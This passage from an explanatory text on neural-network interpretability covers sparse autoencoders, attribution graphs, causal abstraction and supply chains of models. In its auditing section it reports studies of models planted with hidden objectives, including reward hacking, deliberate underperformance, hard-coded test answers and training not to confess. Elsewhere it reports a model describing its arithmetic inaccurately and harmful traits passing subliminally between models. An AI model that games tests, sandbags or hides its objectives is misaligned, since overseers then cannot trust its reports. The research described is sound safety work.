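| Red light and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single feature comes back perfectly, because ReLU removes the traces it leaves on the other two. Two features together come back at half strength, and three cancel out. This is called interference, and it matters less when features are rarer. If each feature is present in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, then 99% of the pictures that contain any of them contain only one. If each is present in half the pictures, that share drops to 43%. Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained a network to store five features in two numbers. The network stored only the two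 most important features when features were common, but more than two when they were rare.

The stored numbers are confusing when examined one at a time, because the first is −0.5 for both a dog and snow, while the second is 0.87 for a dog and −0.87 for snow. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, where far more directions can be nearly at right angles to each other, so they could in principle store many more features than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

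*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test. The researchers took a layer from a model trained on ordinary text. The layer had 8,192 neurons, only a few of which could be active at once. They trained a layer with 1,024 neurons and no such restriction to imitate it. The small layer reproduced the large one's outputs with a normalised squared error of about 8%, so a narrow layer can approximate a much wider, sparser one. The researchers trained the small layer only to copy the large one, so the test doesn't show whether ordinary training leads to the same kind of compression.

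### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, the developer has to find the directions before it can read anything. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that someone trains for this purpose on the activations of the first. It takes an activation *h* and encodes it as a much longer list *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(enc)(*h* − *b*₀) + *b*₁)

It then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

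*ĥ* = *W*(dec)*f* + *b*₀

In the classic version, the loss has two parts:

*L* = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first part grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second adds a penalty, scaled by the number λ, for every entry of *f* that isn't zero, so training tends to produce explanations that use few entries. Some newer versions drop this second part and keep only the largest few entries. Each entry of *f* is meant to stand for one feature, and a person or another language model labels it by looking at the texts or pictures for which it is largest.

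In the toy example, an SAE can get the strength of features wrong even if it has learned exactly the right three directions. For a picture with only a red light, the loss is (1 − *f*₁)² + λ*f*₁. If λ is 0.1, this is smallest when *f*₁ is 0.95, so the sparsity penalty alone makes the SAE understate the feature by 5%. For a picture with a red light and a dog, a simple encoder that uses those directions gives both features a value of 0.5 instead of 1, and *ĥ* is half of *h*. By the usual measure, the SAE still accounts for 75% of the signal.

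The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, *h* − *ĥ*, is an error term with no labels. When researchers run a language model on the reconstruction instead of the real activation, it usually predicts text somewhat worse, so the model must have been using part of what is missing. Rare things are especially likely to end up in the error term. If sideways traffic lights appear in one picture out of ten thousand, giving them their own feature hardly lowers the average loss, so the SAE may have no feature for the case that worries the developer.

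The features it does find can also mislead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two known problems, splitting and absorption. In splitting, one concept is divided among several narrower features. In absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a feature labelled "traffic light" might stay at zero for red lights because a separate "red traffic light" feature activates instead. A developer who looked only at the first feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the light.

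Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a single-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which led to a wave of work on larger models. Much of the enthusiasm had faded by 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Chris Olah, who worked on *Towards Monosemanticity*, has said that much of what is in a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

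### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't tell the developer how they led to the answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show that. They rely on transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to produce an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. A transcoder therefore stands in for the MLP's computation, while an SAE describes its state at one point. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to every later one. These replacements are large. The one that Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes for GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, has 589,824 features, or 16 for every neuron it replaces.

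To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers run the model and hold fixed its attention pattern and the factors that rescale activations between layers. They also add error nodes that make up the difference between the transcoders' output and the real output. The effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's value times the weight between them. If the "Dallas" feature has the value 2.0 and its weight towards "Texas" is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. The researchers work backwards from the answer, drop the small contributions and group similar features together. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the corresponding activations in that model.

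Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital.

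The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from these successes. Even in those cases, a graph captures only part of the computation. The graphs also treat the attention pattern as fixed, which is a serious gap for the driving assistant because attention carries information from the picture to the answer. A graph could show that evidence for "red" came from the patch with the lamp, but not why the model drew on that patch and ignored the one with the brake lights.

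In an example from the same research, the model was asked for 36 + 59 and answered 95. The graph showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer can only be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is probably because the training texts contain many explanations of how to carry the 1, whereas the model had to learn its own way of getting sums right in a single step.

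So a developer can't learn how the assistant recognised a red light by asking it. A model may be able to put some of its internal representations into words but not others, a division that Gurnee and colleagues studied in July 2026. The two addition paths seem to be among those it can't put into words. Reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is better evidence, because the model computes its later words partly from that text, but the written reasoning can still leave out steps that take place only in the activations.

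### When simpler methods work better

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Ordinary linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of messages missing from their training data. Probes that used SAE features did worse on those new kinds. The team moved much of its effort to other methods.

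SAEs also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding concepts in a model and using them to steer its output. *Methodological disaster zone* cites this result, along with the complaint that training SAEs is more art than science. Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often do better.

These tests are a little unfair to SAEs, because a probe can only find a concept that someone has already named and collected examples of, while an SAE can find features that nobody was looking for. But a developer who already knows what to look for, such as the colour of a lamp, should probably start with a probe.

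### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues found that, at least for one simple task, tracing a computation neuron by neuron doesn't require the huge number of neurons we would expect if superposition spreads every feature across many of them. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much more strongly it predicted the right verb, "have", than the wrong one, "has". They then looked for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that accounts for this difference.

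To select the neurons, they compared each sentence with a copy in which the subject had changed from plural to singular or the reverse. A neuron's score is the change in its value between the two, multiplied by how strongly the model's preference depends on that neuron. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average values. If *m* is the size of the preference, *M* the full model, *C* the circuit alone and ∅ the model with everything averaged out, then

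faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

For example, if the preference is 4.0 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged out and 3.8 with only the circuit left intact, faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, is measured with only the circuit averaged out, and a good circuit scores close to 0. On held-out sentences, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

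Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than SAE features, partly because many of them examined an MLP's output vector, a shorter vector made by mixing the neurons, instead of the neurons themselves. Elhage and colleagues had explained that single numbers in such a vector mean little, because one could scramble its coordinates, undo the scrambling in the next set of weights, and have exactly the same model. Using the neurons before the mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better method of scoring the neurons closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

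Neurons also have no error term, because they are the model's own parts rather than an approximation of them. In the SAE comparison, a circuit could include the error term, so an "explanation" might contain a node for whatever the SAE had failed to explain. Using neurons requires no extra training either. Arora and colleagues traced the question about state capitals in neurons as well, and found small groups that represent the step from city to state. Steering those groups changed the answer.

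Choosing between "have" and "has" in sentences built from four templates is a very narrow task. Finding a small circuit for it doesn't show that a more complex behaviour would have one. Also, 200 neurons can control the choice of verb even if none of them has a meaning that a person could name.

### Are most neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have a single meaning, which he calls a working hypothesis. He had helped to establish the opposite view by co-writing the 2020 paper that made famous a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. After looking at the neuron's pictures again, he decided that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after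 all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further cases help test his explanation, because anyone can find something that two pictures have in common after the fact, but the V shape also predicts how the neuron will respond to other pictures. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

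He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then extends to related things. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

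Cammarata's strongest argument is an experiment with InceptionV1, the image model that contains the V-shape neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been readable. He retrained the model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then varied the model's size by a factor of 300. Under the superposition account, a smaller network should represent more unrelated things with each neuron. He found instead that the smaller networks' neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

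For language models, he gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron, called poles, separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the numbers depend on the definition of "one thing" and on how far one looks into a neuron's weaker activations. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

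The apparent rise since 2023 from 1.7% to 90% of neurons being interpretable doesn't compare like with like, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. The 1.7% figure is for GPT-2 XL and came from an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started. A fairer comparison is with his new estimate for the same model, which is that about 70% of its neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500, as Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but how generously he judged the neurons matters much more. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

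This disagreement over terms matters in practice. Suppose a neuron in the driving assistant responds strongly to red traffic lights and weakly to brake lights. By Cammarata's count it is clean, because it has one main function and a small related one. But the weak response to brake lights could make the assistant answer "red" at a green light behind a row of braking cars.

Other critics object that labelled neurons do not yet explain the model. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises several responses collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Hilton's is about how a whole model works,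 while Cammarata's is about what single neurons respond to.

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers, and every neuron can affect every neuron in a later layer, which makes about 46 billion possible direct connections. Nanda worries that two neurons with harmless meanings may do something unexpected when active together. Cammarata accepts that the importance of such combinations is an open question, but he expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each neuron someone understands limits what its neighbours could be doing.

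Arora and colleagues' result supports one of his claims, that neurons are a workable unit for tracing a computation, whether or not most of them have clear meanings. The evidence for his other claims is still an essay and an audit that its author calls preliminary. The technical paper meant to document the audit had not been published when IBTimes UK reported on the dispute.

### What a developer can do with these readings

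Of the four grades of understanding, these methods help most with explaining. Suppose the assistant answers "green" at a red light. An attribution graph or a circuit of neurons could suggest that the answer depended on the position of the lit lamp, and the developer could test this by changing the relevant activations. But this would explain only one answer, and if Anthropic's experience is a guide, the methods may not produce such an explanation for most prompts.

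Developers can also change a model's behaviour by editing its internals, as the "Sacramento" answer and the earlier Golden Gate Bridge example show. For most changes, though, rewriting the prompt or training on more examples takes fewer resources and tends to work at least as well. A record of past answers is still better for predicting ordinary behaviour. For warnings from inside the model, linear probes have usually worked better than SAEs.

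None of these methods can bound what the assistant does on unfamiliar inputs. To promise that it will never answer "green" at a red light, the developer would have to know everything that could push it towards "green" in any picture. A graph describes how the model processes a single picture, and an SAE leaves a remainder without labels. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even if Cammarata's figures are right, nobody has worked out what tens of thousands of them do.

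## How a developer can check an explanation of a module

An explanation of a module can fit all the evidence a developer has examined and still be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs help with the first two. Testing is difficult because nobody has a correct description of a trained network to compare with.

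### Neuroscience on a microchip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods of neuroscience to a system that people already understand, a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Commodore 64. Engineers know how this chip works at every level. It fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out with small units such as registers, which hold numbers, and adders. The simulation also provided the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain.

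Researchers removed transistors from a chip one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. These 385 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and testing other games would probably have identified different ones. But someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that it has special transistors for Donkey Kong.

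Recording activity was misleading too. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting that brightness.

The parts of a trained network may be more specialised than a microprocessor's transistors, but the removal experiment is still a warning. Interventions are supposed to be better evidence than correlations, yet removing a part can show that a result depends on that part while revealing little about what the part contributes.

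### A neuron with three meanings

The choice of examples can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran several collections of sentences through BERT, an early language model, and listed the sentences that gave a neuron its highest values. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. Those from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one collection would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

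Many other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten top sentences, and both found one for 20 of 25 neurons. They also both found one for 27 of 33 random directions, which are mixtures of neuron values that nobody had reason to think meaningful. Both found a pattern in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. The top sentences did have something in common, but that was not evidence that the neuron represented it.

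Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the embedding space, so the furthest sentences differ between collections.

The "neurons" in this study are single numbers in a layer's output vector, whereas Cammarata examined units inside an MLP, so the result doesn't refute his claim that most neurons have one meaning. But labelling any neuron from the examples that activate it most carries the same risk. A developer who labels a neuron "red light" from daytime photographs should check the label on photographs taken at night.

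### Predicting the effect of a swap

A stricter check is to use the explanation to predict the result of an intervention, usually an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, then replaces an internal value in the first run with the corresponding value from the second. If the explanation is right about what the value stands for, the new output will match the prediction.

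For example, a small network might receive three numbers and output (*a* + *b*) × *c*. The proposed explanation has two steps:

*s* = *a* + *b*,  *y* = *s* × *c*

For the input (2, 3, 4), the sum is 5 and the output is 20. For the input (4, 2, 1), the sum is 6 and the output is 6. If some part of the network holds the sum, copying that part's value from the second run into the first should change the output from 20 to 6 × 4 = 24. If the output stays at 20, the network isn't using that part for the sum. If it changes to 28, the part probably holds only the first number, *a*, since (4 + 3) × 4 = 28.

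Causal abstraction generalises this idea. An algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out several versions of the definition. In the version that researchers mostly use, with *h* as the part of the network that supposedly holds *s*, the requirement is

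*N*(*x*; *h* ← *h*(*x*′)) = *A*(*x*; *s* ← *s*(*x*′)), for all inputs *x* and *x*′

On the left, the network *N* runs on *x* with *h* set to the value it has for *x*′. On the right, the algorithm *A* runs on *x* with *s* set to the value it has for *x*′. If *x* and *x*′ are the same, the swap changes nothing, and the formula only requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answer. For an algorithm with several intermediate steps, the two sides must also agree when several values change at once. Researchers can't test every pair of inputs, so they report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of tested swaps for which the two sides agree.

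In a trained network, the sum may not be in any single neuron. Suppose the network has two hidden neurons and works like this:

*h*₁ = *a* + *b* + *c*,  *h*₂ = *a* + *b* − *c*,  *y* = (*h*₁² − *h*₂²) / 4

The output is always (*a* + *b*) × *c*, because (*s* + *c*)² − (*s* − *c*)² = 4*sc*. The neurons hold 9 and 1 for the first input, and 7 and 5 for the second.

| Value moved from the second run | Neurons afterwards | Output |
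|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 1 | 20 |
| First neuron | 7, 1 | 12 |
| Second neuron | 9, 5 | 14 |
| Half the neurons' total | 10, 2 | 24 |

Only the last swap gives the predicted 24. Half the sum of the two neurons' values is *a* + *b*, and half their difference is *c*. In that swap, the researcher converts the first run's values to these two quantities, 5 and 4, replaces the 5 with the second run's 6, and converts back. Sutter and colleagues call such a conversion an alignment map.

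This test can reject an explanation that gives the right answer every time. For example, a rival explanation might be that the network computes *a* × *c* and *b* × *c* separately, then adds them. If so, moving *a* × *c* from the second run into the first should give 4 + 12 = 16, and moving it from a run on (5, 1, 1) should give 5 + 12 = 17. But the neurons hold the same values, 7 and 5, for both inputs, so no swap at this layer could produce different results.

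### Several explanations can pass

A different explanation passes just as well, namely that the network forms a sum and a difference, squares both and subtracts. Two neurons hold the sum and the difference, so every swap has the predicted effect. With exact arithmetic, both explanations predict the same output. But on a chip that keeps only three significant digits, the input (6,000, 4,000, 1) gives neuron values of 10,001 and 9,999, which both round to 10,000, and the network outputs 0. A network that added and then multiplied would correctly output 10,000 on the same chip, so a developer who had accepted the first explanation would not have expected this error.

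Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, searched through the possible explanations of tiny networks and found many incompatible ones that passed the tests. More than one algorithm could match a network perfectly, and a single algorithm could match it in several places.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. If several explanations correctly predict how the driving assistant responds to a repainted lamp, the developer can use any of them to predict that response. But they may predict different responses to fog, and then the developer can't use them to set limits on what the assistant will do there. The developer has to find a picture for which the explanations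 predict different responses and test the assistant on it.

### When the map does the work

The alignment map in the example only adds, subtracts and divides by two, but the definition requires only that the map be reversible. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow maps of any complexity, then under a few conditions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The most important conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some setting that leads to it.

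The proof relies, roughly, on a layer losing no information about the input. The layer's values then identify the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate from them whatever the algorithm would calculate. After a swap, the map can calculate the answer the algorithm requires and produce hidden values that make the network output it. The swap has the predicted effect even though the map, rather than the network, runs the algorithm. The two-neuron network is an exception because its hidden layer keeps only the sum of *a* and *b*. Large language models seem to keep nearly all the information about their input.

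Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on real networks, including some with random weights, which had learned nothing. In one task, a language model reads a text such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" and should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to the random-weight models of every size tested. They also matched it, less closely, to two small trained models that can't do the task.

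In a simpler task, a network receives two pairs of items and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. With linear maps (weighted sums like the one in the example), the fit between network and algorithm was much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. This difference disappeared with more flexible maps, so it may not show where the network keeps the information. The flexible maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50%.

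An explanation that fits an untrained network this well can't describe what training produced. The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, which makes the test informative again. In the task with the names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the trained version of the largest model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

The restriction to linear maps needs a justification, though. Researchers usually appeal to the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. A lot of work supports it, but there is also strong evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways, and a linear test could reject a correct explanation of those concepts. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for the task with the names, but admit they can't formally justify this and recommend deciding case by case. Even linear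 maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, so they too may have computed part of the answer. Probes raise the same problem, since a complicated probe may itself learn a fact that it is supposed to read from the network.

Researchers also disagree about when a successful swap is misleading. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond to the claim that swaps of this kind can create illusions. They show that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its maps. Geiger helped develop the criticized method, so he isn't neutral, but the reply suggests that the details of fitting a map can determine the result.

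Testing the map on new kinds of input is a partial safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the match was poor. The developer of the driving assistant could fit a map on photographs from some cities and test it on photographs from others. The developer could also repeat the procedure on a copy of the module with random weights. If the copy scores as well as the trained module, the result isn't evidence of what the module learned.

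### The smallest circuit

A circuit found by hand or by a rule of thumb may include neurons that it doesn't need. A method that always found the smallest set of neurons sufficient for a given answer would avoid this. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation such a method would take for networks made only of MLP layers. They showed that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows moderately with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

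Finding the smallest circuit by trying every subset of 100 neurons, at a billion subsets per second, would take about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods are much faster on some networks, but no known method is much faster on all of them. The problem is still hard for shallow networks, and many versions of it are still hard even if the developer accepts a circuit that is only close to the smallest.

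These results concern the networks of a given size that are hardest to analyze. They don't show that ordinary training produces such networks, or that a developer needs the smallest circuit. The circuit of roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for choosing between "have" and "has" is useful even if 150 would have been enough.

Adolfi and colleagues think experiments also point to real difficulty, because current search methods often disagree with each other or return circuits that don't behave like the full network. Returning circuits that don't match the network's behavior is a serious problem. But we would also expect methods to disagree if a network contains several equally good circuits. In that case, the disagreement isn't evidence that any one of them is hard to find.

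The paper also describes an easier goal, the quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit is sufficient for the answer and contains at least one neuron it needs, though others may be unnecessary. To find one quickly, a developer can put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. With none removed, the network gives its usual answer, and with all removed it presumably doesn't, so at some point a single removal changes the answer. By repeatedly halving the search range, a developer could find such a point among the 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in about 19 runs.

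A circuit like this only has to reproduce the network's answer for a known input. To guarantee anything about every foggy street, the developer would need a circuit that agrees with the network on inputs nobody has listed, which is a harder problem. Newer work such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The hardness results don't rule this out for particular networks.

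### Planting a property and looking for it

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. Researchers can do something similar with trained networks by training a known property into a model and asking investigators who don't know about it to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues studied a model with a hidden objective. The model was a reward hacker, meaning that it exploited flaws in the scoring used in training, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a separate exercise by Taylor and colleagues, access to only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

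Three successes out of four show that such an investigation can work, but one model is too few to compare methods. A team also can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent investigate 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it and with documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method.

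The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
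| Summaries of conversations from an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

None of the three most successful tools reads activations. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts, but two of the helper tools raised them to 15.

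Correct evidence from inside a model didn't always lead to a correct explanation. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the tests' expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. These features pointed towards the cheating, but the agent investigating the model kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

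A developer can use these success rates to work out what to conclude when a search finds nothing. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would find such a behaviour 58% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, so an empty result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

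The assumption about false alarms is generous. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the agent's task was to identify it, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a normal model. This is a concern because models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't.

The rates may also differ for properties that arise in training without anyone planting them. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. But they also trained their models not to confess, and nobody has trained the driving assistant to hide its reliance on the lamp's position. A developer who relies on the benchmark could therefore be too confident or too pessimistic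 about finding such a fault.

The developer can make the exercise more realistic by letting a fault arise as it would in practice. It could train one copy of the connector on ordinary photographs, where the red lamp is nearly always at the top, and another on photographs where the order of the lamps varies. After checking with repainted lamps that only the first copy makes the assistant depend on position, it would give both copies to a colleague and ask which one has this fault. If the colleague's method can't tell the copies apart, then finding no such fault in the real assistant with that method is no reason to think the fault is absent.

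## What a developer can know about modules supplied by others

The developer of the driving assistant trained only the connector. What it can find out about the history of the vision encoder and the language model depends on what the suppliers delivered and what they wrote down.

### What the supplier delivers

Some suppliers deliver a network's weights along with the code that trained it. Many deliver the weights with just enough code to run them. Others keep the network on their own computers and let customers send inputs and receive outputs through an interface.

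| What the developer wants to know | Weights and training code | Weights alone | Interface only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data shaped the module? | Unknown unless the supplier also publishes the data | Supplier's word | Supplier's word |
| What did the supplier filter out? | The code may show the rule, but not what it removed | Supplier's word | Supplier's word |
| Which earlier model did it start from? | Usually visible in the code | Often named in a configuration file | Supplier's word |
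| Has it changed since the developer tested it? | The developer can check | The developer can check | The developer can't rule it out |

A developer that has a module's weights can check whether the module has changed by calculating a checksum, a short code that depends on every number in the file, and comparing it with the one it saved at testing. A developer that has only an interface can only send the same questions again and compare the answers. If an update changes one answer in a hundred, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 saved questions will get a different answer. But this works only if the module always gives the same answer to the same question, and many language models don't.

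A developer can learn little about a module's training data from its weights. The weights may contain traces of the data, such as the untrained vocabulary entries that Land and Bartolo looked for, but the developer can't tell from them which photographs the supplier used or threw away.

If the developer had had only an interface to the language model, it could not have trained the connector. It would have had to buy a complete vision-language model and do without probes, attribution graphs and every other method that needs activations. It could still have questioned the model, which is how the most successful tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits worked.

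### The same few ancestors

Most published models are modified versions of someone else's. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counts 52,227 language-model releases on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, as of March 2024. All of them came from fewer than 300 base models, and 85.8% came from the 15 most popular. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models of all kinds, some of them several generations deep, and finds that related models resemble each other. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

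These counts are only a rough guide to how far a fault could spread, because many releases are experiments that nobody uses. They also don't count vision encoders separately, though developers share those too. LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and the first Molmo models all started from the same 336-pixel CLIP encoder. A visual difference that this encoder barely records could be missing in all three, unless later training restored it.

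Shared parts matter most when a developer uses one product to check another. Suppose the developer adds a second assistant from a different company, and each assistant misreads one red light in 100. If their errors are independent, both misread the same light one time in 10,000. But if half of each assistant's errors come from a fault in an encoder they share, both misread the same light about one time in 200, which is 50 times as often. The products may have different names, prices and language models, so the developer would know they share an encoder only if both companies disclosed their encoders.

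### Owls in lists of numbers

Traits can also pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait produces training examples unrelated to it, and a student model trained on those examples acquires the trait anyway.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and trained another copy of GPT-4.1, without the instruction, on the rest. When they asked this second copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Copies trained on numbers from a model without the instruction chose owls 12% of the time.

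EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* reports that the researchers found similar increases for other animals and for trees. They also used teachers with harmful tendencies, and the students of these teachers encouraged crime and violence even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Owls* that it did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits did pass between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. But Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) note in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that those answers still contained hints of the trait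 after filtering, so the students may simply have picked up on those.

### Why a shared starting point matters

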